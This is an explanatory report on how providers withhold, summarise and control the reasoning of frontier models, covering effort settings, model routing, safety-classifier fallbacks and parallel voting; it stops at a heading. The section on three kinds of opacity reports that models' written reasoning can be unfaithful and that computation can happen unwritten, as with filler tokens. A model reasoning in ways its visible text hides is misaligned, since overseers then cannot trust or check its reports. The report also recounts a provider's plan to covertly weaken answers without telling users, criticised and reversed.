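# Hidden reasoning in frontier AI models and the limits on developers' control over it

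## What reasoning models do before they answer

A reasoning model is a language model that generates working before it gives an answer. Given a bug to fix, it may produce several thousand words of guesses, checks and abandoned attempts, and then a two-paragraph reply. *Providers*, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the leading closed models and offer them through an interface, withhold this working. A *developer*, a person or firm that builds an application on a provider's model, gets the answer, sometimes with a summary of the working and an encrypted copy of it. The developer pays for all of the working but cannot read it and can only partly steer it.

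### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes formally. An input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. A fixed stack of hidden layers then transforms these vectors, using a mechanism called attention in every layer to let each position draw on the positions before it. The output layer produces one new token from the last vector. The model appends that token to the text and runs again on the longer text.

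Within a run, a model computes with vectors, and a result that has reached the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. This is why intermediate text helps on hard problems. Iterated squaring, for example, means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and repeating this a thousand times. Each round needs the result of the previous one, and researchers conjecture that the rounds can't be done in parallel. A model that answers at once must fit all thousand rounds into its fixed number of layers, while a model that writes down each remainder only has to compute one round at a time.

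Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formally proved this intuition in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers immediately can compute only what very shallow logic circuits can, and such circuits cannot tell whether most of their inputs are 1. If the same kind of transformer first writes T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. The team also trained small transformers on four tasks. A shallow model can learn modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, without intermediate tokens. On iterated squaring, composing permutations and evaluating circuits, models without intermediate tokens needed great depth or failed, while models with them succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

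What a model can compute also depends on how much text it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the gain is slight if the number of intermediate tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can recognise every pattern that a finite-state machine can. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with polynomially many tokens, one class of transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Some of these separations rest on unproven conjectures. The theorems also show only what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, not whether training ever finds that setting.

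### Training a model to write long working

At first, people got models to write out intermediate steps before answering by asking for them. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces reasoning models back to the "think step by step" prompts that researchers described in 2022. Developers later added reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. OpenAI gave few details about its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

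The training method is simplest in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model. The model generated 16 outputs for each question, and a program checked the final answers by comparing them with the known result in mathematics or running test cases on code. Outputs earned a reward for a correct answer and for placing the reasoning between markers that separated it from the answer. Each output's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, and each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes all the tokens in high-scoring outputs more likely, including those in the reasoning, even though the content of the reasoning was not graded.

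Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became common in passages where the model reviewed its own steps. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the growing length to the model's own adaptation, but they also contributed to it by doubling the maximum output length at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

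The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the main R1 model, the team added a reward for staying in one language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

Longer reasoning improves a model's results in use as well as in training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's first reasoning model, o1, averaged 74% on the same contest, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, and that o1's accuracy kept rising as it spent longer on each problem. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose logarithmically with the length of its reasoning. This means that each doubling of the reasoning adds roughly the same gain, so the last few points of accuracy require the most additional reasoning.

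### What comes back from one request

A worked example in Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the company's documentation for developers, asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model first generates its *raw reasoning*, the full and unedited text of its working, also known as the chain of thought. That text never reaches the developer in readable form. What may reach the developer is this:

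- **A reasoning summary.** A different model condenses the working, here to a few lines of Euclid's algorithm: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21, so the divisor is 21. The example shows a summary because the request asks for one; Anthropic's newer models leave it out by default.
- **Encrypted reasoning.** A field named "signature" holds a scrambled copy of the full working. The developer can store it and send it back with the next message, so that the model can pick up where it left off, but cannot read it.
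- **The answer**, in ordinary text.
- **A token count.** The working consists of *reasoning tokens*, and the provider bills them as output whether or not it shows them.

Anthropic charges for the model's full reasoning rather than the summary it returns, so the billed token count does not match the text the developer receives. OpenAI's developer guide describes a similar arrangement, in which each response's usage record lists reasoning tokens separately. A response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. A request can also reach its output limit while the model is still reasoning, in which case the developer pays for the reasoning but receives no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

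### Three kinds of opacity

People who complain that a model's reasoning is hidden may mean any of three things. Suppose an app screens job applicants and rejects one.

The text may exist but be *withheld*. In that case, the provider's servers held a passage about this applicant that the developer never saw. The provider chose to withhold it and could reverse that decision.

The text may be readable but *unfaithful*, meaning that it does not reflect what caused the answer. For example, it might cite an applicant's missing qualification when the applicant's name changed the result. When Anthropic first displayed raw reasoning, it warned that its research suggested models very often base decisions on factors they do not mention. DeepSeek's recipe could produce this problem, because a reward that checks only the final answer gives the model no reason to record accurately how it got there. Li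 and colleagues also note earlier findings that prompts containing *incorrect* worked examples can still improve a model's answers, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from having steps at all, whatever they contain.

The computation may also be *unwritten*. The model computes every token, including those in its final answer, in a pass through its hidden layers that leaves no written record. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes an extreme case. On certain problems that split into parallel parts, suitably trained transformers did better when they were given filler, such as a row of dots, before answering than when they answered immediately. The extra tokens gave the network more room to compute, but the text showed none of that computation.

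That last result has a mildly encouraging limit. A dot carries no intermediate result back to the bottom layer, so filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. To solve a problem that needs a long sequence of dependent steps, the model must still write down something informative, though the theorems don't require it to be in English or any other form a person could follow.

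Each kind of opacity needs its own remedy. Publishing the raw reasoning would end the withholding but would not fix unfaithful text. To find unfaithful text, researchers have to change an input and check whether the stated reasons change along with the answer. To study computation that never becomes text, they have to examine the network's internal activity directly. In 2025, Anthropic still only hoped to explain a model's behaviour fully at that level.

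### From o1-preview to Claude 4

OpenAI withheld raw reasoning from the start. When it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it showed ChatGPT users a summary written by a model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the unaltered text as its reasons. Willison, who builds software on language models, called the decision "a big step backwards" the same day. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its reasoning fully visible and its parameters free to download. By 12 February, OpenAI was giving users of its o3-mini model a more detailed account of the reasoning, though still not the raw text. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributed the change to competition from R1. On 24 February, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw reasoning visible, except for rare passages that it encrypted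 because it judged them potentially harmful. It called the display a research preview.

The preview lasted one model generation. Claude 4, released on 22 May 2025, came with summaries of its reasoning, which Anthropic said would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). At the time, Anthropic wrote in *Claude 4* that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need condensing, and that customers who wanted the raw text could ask its sales team. Its current documentation states that the text developers see is never the raw reasoning.

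Google withdrew raw reasoning in two stages. Its programming interface stopped returning the text some months before May 2025, as a Google employee explained in *Massive Regression*, a thread of complaints on the company's developer forum. On 23 May 2025, Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) announced in *Gemini API I/O updates* that the interface would provide summaries for the Gemini 2.5 models, and that summaries had also replaced raw reasoning in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models. Software that called the models directly therefore received a little more text than before, while people working in AI Studio lost the full reasoning. Many of them objected, and VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* described visible reasoning as one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's main advantages over OpenAI's models.

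### The plan, the amount and the visibility

A developer may want to influence the plan a model follows, how much it thinks, and how visible that thinking is. Google's announcement includes a sample request for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. One field sets a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens and another turns on a summary of the thinking, but no field sets the plan.

Visibility is independent of the other two. The Google employee wrote in *Massive Regression* that the summary comes after the fact and has no effect on the model's performance, and Anthropic charges the same whether it returns a summary or an empty block. A developer can describe a plan in the prompt, but OpenAI advises against spelling out every intermediate step and recommends stating the goal, the constraints and the form of the output. If the developer prescribes the steps anyway, any departure from them would show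 in the withheld text. The amount of thinking is the easiest of the three to control, though the controls have become less exact since the 1,024-token budget.

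## How the amount of thinking is set

Developers can ask a model to think more or less, but on the newest models they can no longer specify a number of reasoning tokens. Most providers now offer a few named levels instead. The only exact number developers can still set is a limit on the model's total output, which includes both its reasoning and its answer.

### How a stretch of reasoning ends

The model usually ends its reasoning by writing a special token, the *end marker*, and the tokens after it form the answer. Otherwise, the software running the model stops generating when it reaches a limit, even if the reasoning is unfinished.

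The end marker is one entry in the model's vocabulary. At every step the network gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks a token according to those probabilities. Suppose the marker had a constant probability of 0.1% at each step. The reasoning would run for 1,000 tokens on average, but one run in ten would end within about 105 tokens and one in ten would go on past 2,300. The length varies less in real models, because the marker is very unlikely in the middle of a calculation and much more likely after what looks like a conclusion. Still, the length depends on thousands of token choices, so two runs on the same question are rarely the same length.

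A provider can change how long a model reasons by training it to assign different token probabilities, by adding text to the prompt that shifts those probabilities, or by changing the software that picks the tokens. The leading providers publish little about how they do this, but two open projects from 2025 published their methods in full, including the formulas.

### Forcing the model to stop or go on

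In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of a model's reasoning mainly through software, with a method they called budget forcing. They first took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), and trained it further on just 1,000 questions with reasoning that one of Google's Gemini models had written. To stop the trained model early, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. To keep the model going, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one of the paper's examples, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", continues from the forced "Wait", checks the word again and arrives at three.

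Forced continuations raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics contest that DeepSeek also used. The gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 30. Accuracy leveled off after about six continuations, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

The team also compared budget forcing with other ways of setting the length. One measure, *control*, is the share of test runs A whose length a falls within the requested bounds:

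Control = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max]

The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Another measure, *scaling*, is the average slope of accuracy f against length, taken over every pair of runs in which b is longer than a:

Scaling = average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a)

Budget forcing had perfect control by construction and a positive slope. Writing a token limit into the prompt achieved only 40% control, because the model could not reliably count its own tokens even after being trained to. The team also tried generating answers repeatedly until one had the right length. This also gave perfect control, but the slope was negative, meaning longer answers were less accurate.

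Models tend to write at length when they have taken a wrong turn and need to backtrack, so long reasoning is partly a sign of difficulty. Across ordinary runs, accuracy can therefore fall as reasoning gets longer, even if more thinking would help on each question. Measuring the effect of thinking requires varying the amount on the same questions.

### Training the model to hit a length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) showed in *L1* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow a number in its prompt. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training question, with targets between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

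reward = 1[correct] − α × |n_target − n_actual|, with α = 0.0003

If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer after 1,500 tokens earns 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85, while a wrong answer after exactly 1,000 tokens earns 0. A correct answer earns more than that wrong answer unless it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens.

A second version of the reward treats the number as a maximum:

reward = 1[correct] × clip(α × (n_target − n_actual) + 0.5, 0, 1)

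The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. With the same target, a correct answer earns 0.5 after 1,000 tokens, 0.65 after 500 and 0.35 after 1,500. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model can't increase its reward by giving up early.

The resulting model had 1.5 billion parameters and missed its length targets by about 3% on average on mathematics problems. With limits of roughly 500 or 1,000 tokens, it was about twice as accurate as the s1 method, budget forcing, because L1's model had learned to choose an approach that fits the limit, while budget forcing cuts the model off mid-calculation. L1's model missed its targets by more on subjects outside its training, and results from a small model trained on mathematics are weak evidence about a frontier model that spends an hour editing software.

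DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero had no term for length, yet the model's responses grew much longer during training. A provider that leaves length out of the reward still influences how long the responses are.

At least one provider, Anthropic, now writes the developer's chosen level into the model's prompt, according to an explanation it gave in July 2026. Changing the level between requests therefore prevents the provider from reusing its stored processing of earlier text, known as the prompt cache. A word such as "medium" can only have a consistent effect if training has taught the model what it means, presumably with rewards like L1's.

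Ordinary instructions can also change how much a model thinks. A developer can add "Please think hard before responding" to one message and "Answer directly without deliberating" to the next, which leaves the cached text intact. Anthropic warns that results can depend on the exact wording and recommends changing the level first.

### From token budgets to effort settings

A *token budget* is a number of reasoning tokens that the developer sets as a limit or target. Google's Gemini 2.5 models accepted budgets of between 128 and 32,768 tokens on Pro and up to 24,576 on the smaller Flash. A budget of 0 turned thinking off on Flash but not on Pro, and −1 left the amount to the model.

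The thinking budget was approximate. Google warned that the model might overshoot or undershoot it, and Google Cloud's guide to thinking described it as a soft limit. Even with the budget set to 0, reasoning-like text could still appear in the answer. The guide's sample code sets a budget of 1,024 tokens for the easily factored equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, and the sample token counts range from 885 to 908.

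An *effort setting* is a coarse level, such as low or high, that guides how much a model thinks without fixing a number of tokens. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 25 November 2025) introduced these levels for Google's models and described them as relative guidelines with no strict token guarantee. Gemini 3 still accepted budgets so that older software would keep working, though Google warned of unexpected performance. Two models released in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, reject any request that contains a budget (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026).

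Anthropic made the same change gradually across its Claude models. According to its November 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.5 thinks only if given a budget. Opus 4.6 accepts either a budget, which Anthropic discourages, or *adaptive thinking*, in which the model decides when and how deeply to think. Opus 4.7 and every regular release since then return an error if a budget is set.

The table below covers current models. Anthropic's scale has five levels: low, medium, high, "xhigh" and "max". OpenAI uses the same five and adds "none" and "minimal" at the bottom, but not every model supports every level. The Grok entry comes from *Reasoning*, a documentation page from SpaceXSI, which offers Grok. The Gemini 4 Carbon entry draws partly on ngrok's *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026). ngrok runs a *gateway*, a service that passes developers' requests to several providers.

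| Model | Can the developer turn thinking off? | Token budget | Levels | Also rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Error | On the low-to-max scale | "disabled" |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the thinking before the answer, at high or below | Error | Low to max | "disabled" |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high or below | Error | Low to max | "disabled" at xhigh or max |
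| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Levels instead | Varies by model; includes low and medium | "none" |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | No | Levels instead | Low, medium (default), high | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen | No level for it | Error | Low, medium, high (default), xhigh | "minimal" |
| Grok 4.7 | No | Levels instead | Low, medium, high (default), xhigh | The developer's own stop strings |

A "no" in the second column means the developer cannot guarantee zero thinking, though the model may still skip it. Anthropic tells developers to expect responses without thinking when a request is simple, and ngrok recorded zero reasoning tokens from Gemini 4 Carbon in all five of its tests at the low level.

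A setting can also change on its way to the model. Grok 4.5 has no xhigh level, and SpaceXSI's system treats a request for it as high without returning an error. Vercel, which runs another gateway, has a shared effort setting that keeps low as low but changes every other level to high for Gemini 3 models, so a developer who asks for "minimal" gets the most thinking the model offers. An error is less convenient, but with one the developer knows that the setting had no effect.

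### How closely a level tracks tokens and cost

ngrok's test of Gemini 4 Carbon is small but unusually clear. Its staff gave the model a piece of code for a rate limiter, which is supposed to let each client make a burst of 20 requests and then earn new ones over time. A bug reset the clock on every call, so a client that called too often never earned another request. The staff sent the same code five times at each level. Carbon found the bug in all 15 runs.

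| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens in one run | None | 222 to 485 | 2,723 to 3,545 |
| Price of 1,000 such answers | $1.10 to $1.20 | $3.30 to $6.00 | $28 to $37 |

Each higher level used more reasoning tokens than the one below it, and their ranges did not overlap. But on identical input, the longest run at medium used more than twice as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. An answer at the high setting cost about 28 times as much as one at the low setting, and nearly all of the difference came from text the developer never saw. These costs reflect an introductory price that expired at the end of November, and Google has since doubled its rates.

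The same effort level can also lead to very different run times and costs on different models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, timed leading models on the tasks in its Intelligence Index. At max effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes per task, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 took 6.4 minutes. Sonnet was slower because it wrote more tokens. Costs varied even more. At max effort, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task and Opus 4.8 cost $1.78. Part of that gap comes from the price of each token, but a developer who switches models and keeps the setting at "max" could see a very different bill.

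The setting also controls different things for different developers. Claude's effort setting covers the whole response, so lowering it can shorten the answer as well as the reasoning. OpenAI keeps effort separate from its "pro" mode, which has the model do more work at any effort level.

### The limit that does hold

The effort setting makes longer or shorter reasoning more likely, but the model can still write more or less than expected. With a cap on total output, the provider's software counts tokens and stops the model at the limit. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the cap does not change how the model allocates its thinking. The model may therefore be cut off before it finishes.

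OpenAI's guide includes sample code that shows the result. The code asks GPT-6.2 Astra for a short script that transposes a matrix, at medium effort, with a cap of 300 output tokens. Suppose the model spends all 300 on reasoning:

1. The model begins to reason and writes 300 tokens without producing the end marker.
2. The software reaches the cap and stops. The model has not started its answer.
3. The developer receives a response with the status "incomplete", the output cap as the stated reason, and no text.
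4. OpenAI bills the prompt as input and the 300 reasoning tokens as output.

At Gemini 4 Carbon's current rate of $20 per million output tokens, 300 tokens cost 0.6 cents. The loss on one request is trivial, but an application that automatically retries with the same cap can pay for the same failure repeatedly. Judging by the counts in ngrok's test, a cap of 300 would have left every run at the high setting and at least one at medium without an answer, while runs at low would have had plenty of room. Whether a cap is large enough therefore depends on the setting, which doesn't guarantee any particular length.

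A developer can address truncated responses by allowing more thinking or by asking for less. ngrok reports that Google suggests a cap of at least 32,768 tokens for Carbon. At the current price, a request that used them all would cost about 66 cents, so a cap high enough to be safe only loosely limits spending. To cut costs, Google itself advises lowering the thinking level and leaving the cap high. Anthropic recommends raising the cap if the truncated requests needed the reasoning and lowering the effort if they did not, but a developer who sees only an empty response may not know whether the reasoning was needed.

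Even the hard cap applies only to a single call to the model. In agentic work, the model is called many times as it uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor, so a task with 40 calls capped at 16,000 tokens each could use 640,000. Gemini 4 also lets software continue a response after it stops at the usual maximum of 65,536 tokens, up to a total of about a million tokens including the input.

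### When more thinking does not help

Thinking was wasted on ngrok's bug, since the model got the answer right without any. Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash also found the bug in all five of its runs. The steady gains Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't continue once accuracy reaches 100%. ngrok could have bought 28 answers at the low setting for the price of one at the high setting, and compared them.

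Some models think far more than a question requires. Chen, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2024) report in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that the open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote out 13 solutions in a row when asked for the sum of 2 and 3.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele, Chen and colleagues (2025) built tasks to provoke this effect. One task tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant 61% probability that a fruit is of a certain variety, and asks how many fruits there are. As Claude models reasoned longer, the irrelevant details increasingly distracted them and their accuracy fell. OpenAI's o-series models were less distracted, but tended to mistake questions for famous puzzles with similar wording.

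In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, some models relied less on sensible assumptions, such as the importance of study time, and more on features that had little to do with grades. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. These results show that a higher reasoning level is not always the safe choice. They don't show how often current models abandon a correct answer after more reasoning in ordinary use, because the researchers tested models from 2025 on tasks designed to expose failures.

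Consistent with this evidence, OpenAI recommends xhigh only when a developer's own tests show that the benefit justifies the extra time and cost.

### The case for letting the model decide

Providers argue that the right amount of thinking depends on the request, and that the model sees the request while the developer sets a budget in advance. Anthropic makes this argument for workloads that mix trivial and hard questions, and for long agentic tasks whose steps need different amounts of reasoning. OpenAI says its models adapt within each level, using fewer tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones.

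In a hypothetical workload of 100 requests, 90 need 200 reasoning tokens each and 10 need 10,000 each. A model that used exactly as many tokens as each request needed would use 118,000. With a fixed target of 2,000 tokens per request, it would use 200,000, wasting most of them on the easy requests while giving the hard ones only a fifth of what they need.

This is a good argument against a fixed target, but a much weaker one against a ceiling. A developer could set a ceiling of 10,000 tokens on each request in the same workload, and a model that adapts below it would still use only 118,000 in total. Google's old budgets worked roughly this way, as soft upper limits with dynamic thinking as the default. Adaptive thinking is compatible with a separate limit on reasoning tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 accepts either. L1's second reward trained a model to stay under a stated maximum and use less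 where it could.

A ceiling on reasoning lowers accuracy if it cuts the model off in the middle of a calculation, as happened with s1's method. Switching thinking off can also cause errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, which still allows this at high effort and below, occasionally writes a tool call into its answer as plain text instead of making the call when thinking is off. Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a necessary tool call. Faults like these may help explain why Opus 5.5 no longer allows thinking to be switched off.

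In its guide, Anthropic argues for adaptive thinking but gives no figures comparing it with a fixed budget, and it advises developers to run their own comparison. They can send a representative sample of real requests under each setting and record how often the model thinks, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good the answers are.

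## Model routing, parallel passes and other planning the developer does not set

A developer can choose an effort setting but not how many steps a request goes through or which model carries out each one. The provider's software can choose between models, move a request to another model after a safety check, or run a question several times and return one result. Providers document some of this in detail, but in other cases the only sign of it is a larger token count.

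### The GPT-5 router

A router is a program that reads a request and picks the model that will answer it. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT in August 2025 with GPT-5, which its *Model Release Notes* described as "a single auto-switching system". *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) summarises the published design, in which the router chose between a fast model and a deeper reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its expected complexity, the tools it needed and any intention the user explicitly stated. OpenAI named these signals but did not say how the router weighed them, so users could not predict which model would answer a question.

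Fortune (2025) reported within days of GPT-5's launch that many users had thought it was one newly trained model, and that critics blamed its router for degraded performance. A poor answer could mean that the reasoning model had failed, or that the router had sent a hard question to the fast model.

OpenAI then gave users back the choice in stages. That same month it let them choose between modes called Auto, Fast and Thinking, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, who now got the fast model by default. The Decoder attributed this to users' impatience with reasoning models, which often took minutes to answer. By March 2026 the automatic option was inside a "Configure" menu,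 according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that on 14 September 2026 the company retired automatic switching to the reasoning model for Plus and Pro subscribers, who now choose a thinking level themselves.

ChatGPT can still switch models "for safety purposes", and it also switches when users run out of their allowance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that subscribers on the $200 plan who reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking.

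ChatGPT has not always shown users clearly when the router switched models. In autumn 2025 the router sent conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, and later to an updated fast model. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. With GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT might show no sign of thinking if the router used the reasoning model only briefly.

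Choosing a level by hand doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of thinking either. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two levels of GPT-5.2 Thinking, Standard and Light, and accidentally shortened a third, Extended. It restored Extended 25 days later. Until then, users who chose Extended got less thinking under the same label.

All of this happened in ChatGPT. Developers who use OpenAI's API name a model in each request, so they avoid the router but not the other hidden steps.

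### When a safety check changes the model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, programs that check requests for restricted topics. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking or biology, Claude's apps sent the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. According to the original system card, the safety document published with the model, the safeguards for these requests would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the network's internal activity in a chosen direction) or applying a small set of retrained parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

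Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the motive. The company worried about speeding up other AI companies that might lack comparable safeguards, and its terms already banned the use of Claude to build competing models. Critics replied that a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't. Their objection holds even though only a small percentage of requests were affected, because anyone working on machine learning who got a poor answer from Fable 5 had to wonder whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose.

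Anthropic backed down on 10 June. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The article describes the first version as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the text Willison quoted shows that Fable 5 itself would have answered. A label naming the model would therefore have been accurate but still misleading.

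According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the apps now switch models by default when a request is flagged, show a notice and label the response with the model that wrote it. Opus 5 answers flagged requests about biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, and Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive hacking. If users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

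Developers get a refusal and its category unless they ask for a fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens if they do:

1. The classifier declines the request and assigns it a category, such as "cyber".
2. Anthropic's system picks the model it recommends for that category. It does not publish this list for each model, but a developer can name up to three fallback models instead.
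3. The chosen model answers. The response includes that model's name, a marker at the point of the handoff and a separate token count for each attempt.
4. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation that allow fallbacks usually go straight to the fallback model. These responses carry no handoff marker, because no model has declined anything. The model's name and the usage record still show what happened.

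Developers can therefore detect every switch if their software checks the right fields. If the classifier triggers a switch while Fable 5 is streaming an answer, the first event has already named Fable 5 as the model, so software that reads only that event will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5. The fallback model continues from the partial answer but receives only the visible text, so it doesn't have Fable 5's hidden reasoning.

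The classifiers also check web pages, files and stored memories that the model reads, so a retrieved document can trigger a refusal or a change of model even if the user's own text would not.

These switches complicated independent tests of Fable 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, logged each one as a separate event, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators had to search the logs to identify the tasks Opus 4.8 had answered. They could either try to measure Fable 5 alone or score the service as customers would experience it, including refusals and fallbacks. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, has since automated part of the log search by recording which model produced each response, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

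### More work behind one answer

Some modes use more computation on a request and still return a single answer. For its "pro" mode, OpenAI bills the total tokens used to produce the answer at the model's standard rates. In describing the mode, OpenAI does not say how many passes it makes or how it produces the final answer. A bill for 60,000 tokens could reflect one long attempt or five attempts of 12,000 tokens each, and those would be very different kinds of evidence that the answer is right.

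When Google brought Deep Think mode to its Gemini app in August 2025, it wrote that the model generates many ideas in parallel and may revise or combine them before it answers. Google did not give the number of parallel lines of reasoning or the rule for choosing among them.

In the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, SpaceXSI uses the effort setting to control how many agents, or separate instances of the model, work together on a request. The setting has four levels but the only possible counts are 4 and 16, so at least two levels must give the same number of agents. On Grok 4.3, the same setting controls how deeply the model reasons, so a developer who switches between the two models and leaves it at "high" is requesting something quite different.

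OpenAI lets ChatGPT users see part of the model's plan. Since March 2026, the reasoning model in ChatGPT has been able to outline its approach at the start, and users can redirect it while it works. Since 16 October, GPT-6 Pro has been able to divide a task among several agents, and users can follow their progress and open each completed task. The model still makes the plan, but users can object if they see an agent going in the wrong direction.

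### What voting adds and what it hides

Parallel sampling means running the same question through a model several times. The runs differ because the software picks each token partly at random. The simplest way to combine them is to take a vote and return the most common answer. OpenAI has not disclosed whether pro mode does this, but vote counts illustrate how much any mode can discard when it returns only the winning answer.

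Take a question with two possible answers that are equally likely at the outset. The model makes five independent passes, and each is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if three, four or five passes are right:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

So voting raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%, for five times the work. With 25 passes it would reach about 85%.

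How far to trust an answer depends on how the votes split. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. After a 3 to 2 split, two votes on each side cancel and the odds are 1.5 to 1. After a 5 to 0 split, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1.

| Split | How often it occurs | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|---|
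| 3 to 2 | 57.6% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 33.6% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 8.8% | 88% |

The most common outcome is a 3 to 2 split, which is no better evidence than a single pass. If an interface returns only the winning answer, the developer can't tell that split from a wider margin and has to treat every answer as 68% reliable.

Out of 1,000 such questions, the majority would be wrong on about 317, and about 230 of those errors would come from the 576 questions that split 3 to 2. A developer who could see the vote count could send questions with close votes to a person and let the unanimous answers through.

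Real passes are less informative than independent ones because they come from the same model and tend to share its mistakes. If all five passes always agreed, their unanimous answer would be right only 60% of the time, the same as a single pass. Voting also lowers accuracy when the model favors a wrong answer. If each of five independent passes were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 32% of the time.

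OpenAI has used agreement between attempts to test reliability. When it released o3-pro in June 2025, it counted the model as successful on a question only if all four of its attempts were correct. A model with an independent 60% chance of being correct on each attempt would pass that test about 13% of the time.

Developers can see the vote count if they send five ordinary requests and count the answers in their own code. This works well for numbers and categories because code can easily check whether two answers match. Five essays or programs will rarely be identical, so a test or another model has to choose among them. If the provider runs the selection, the developer may not see that test or model either.

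### Older settings that the newest models reject

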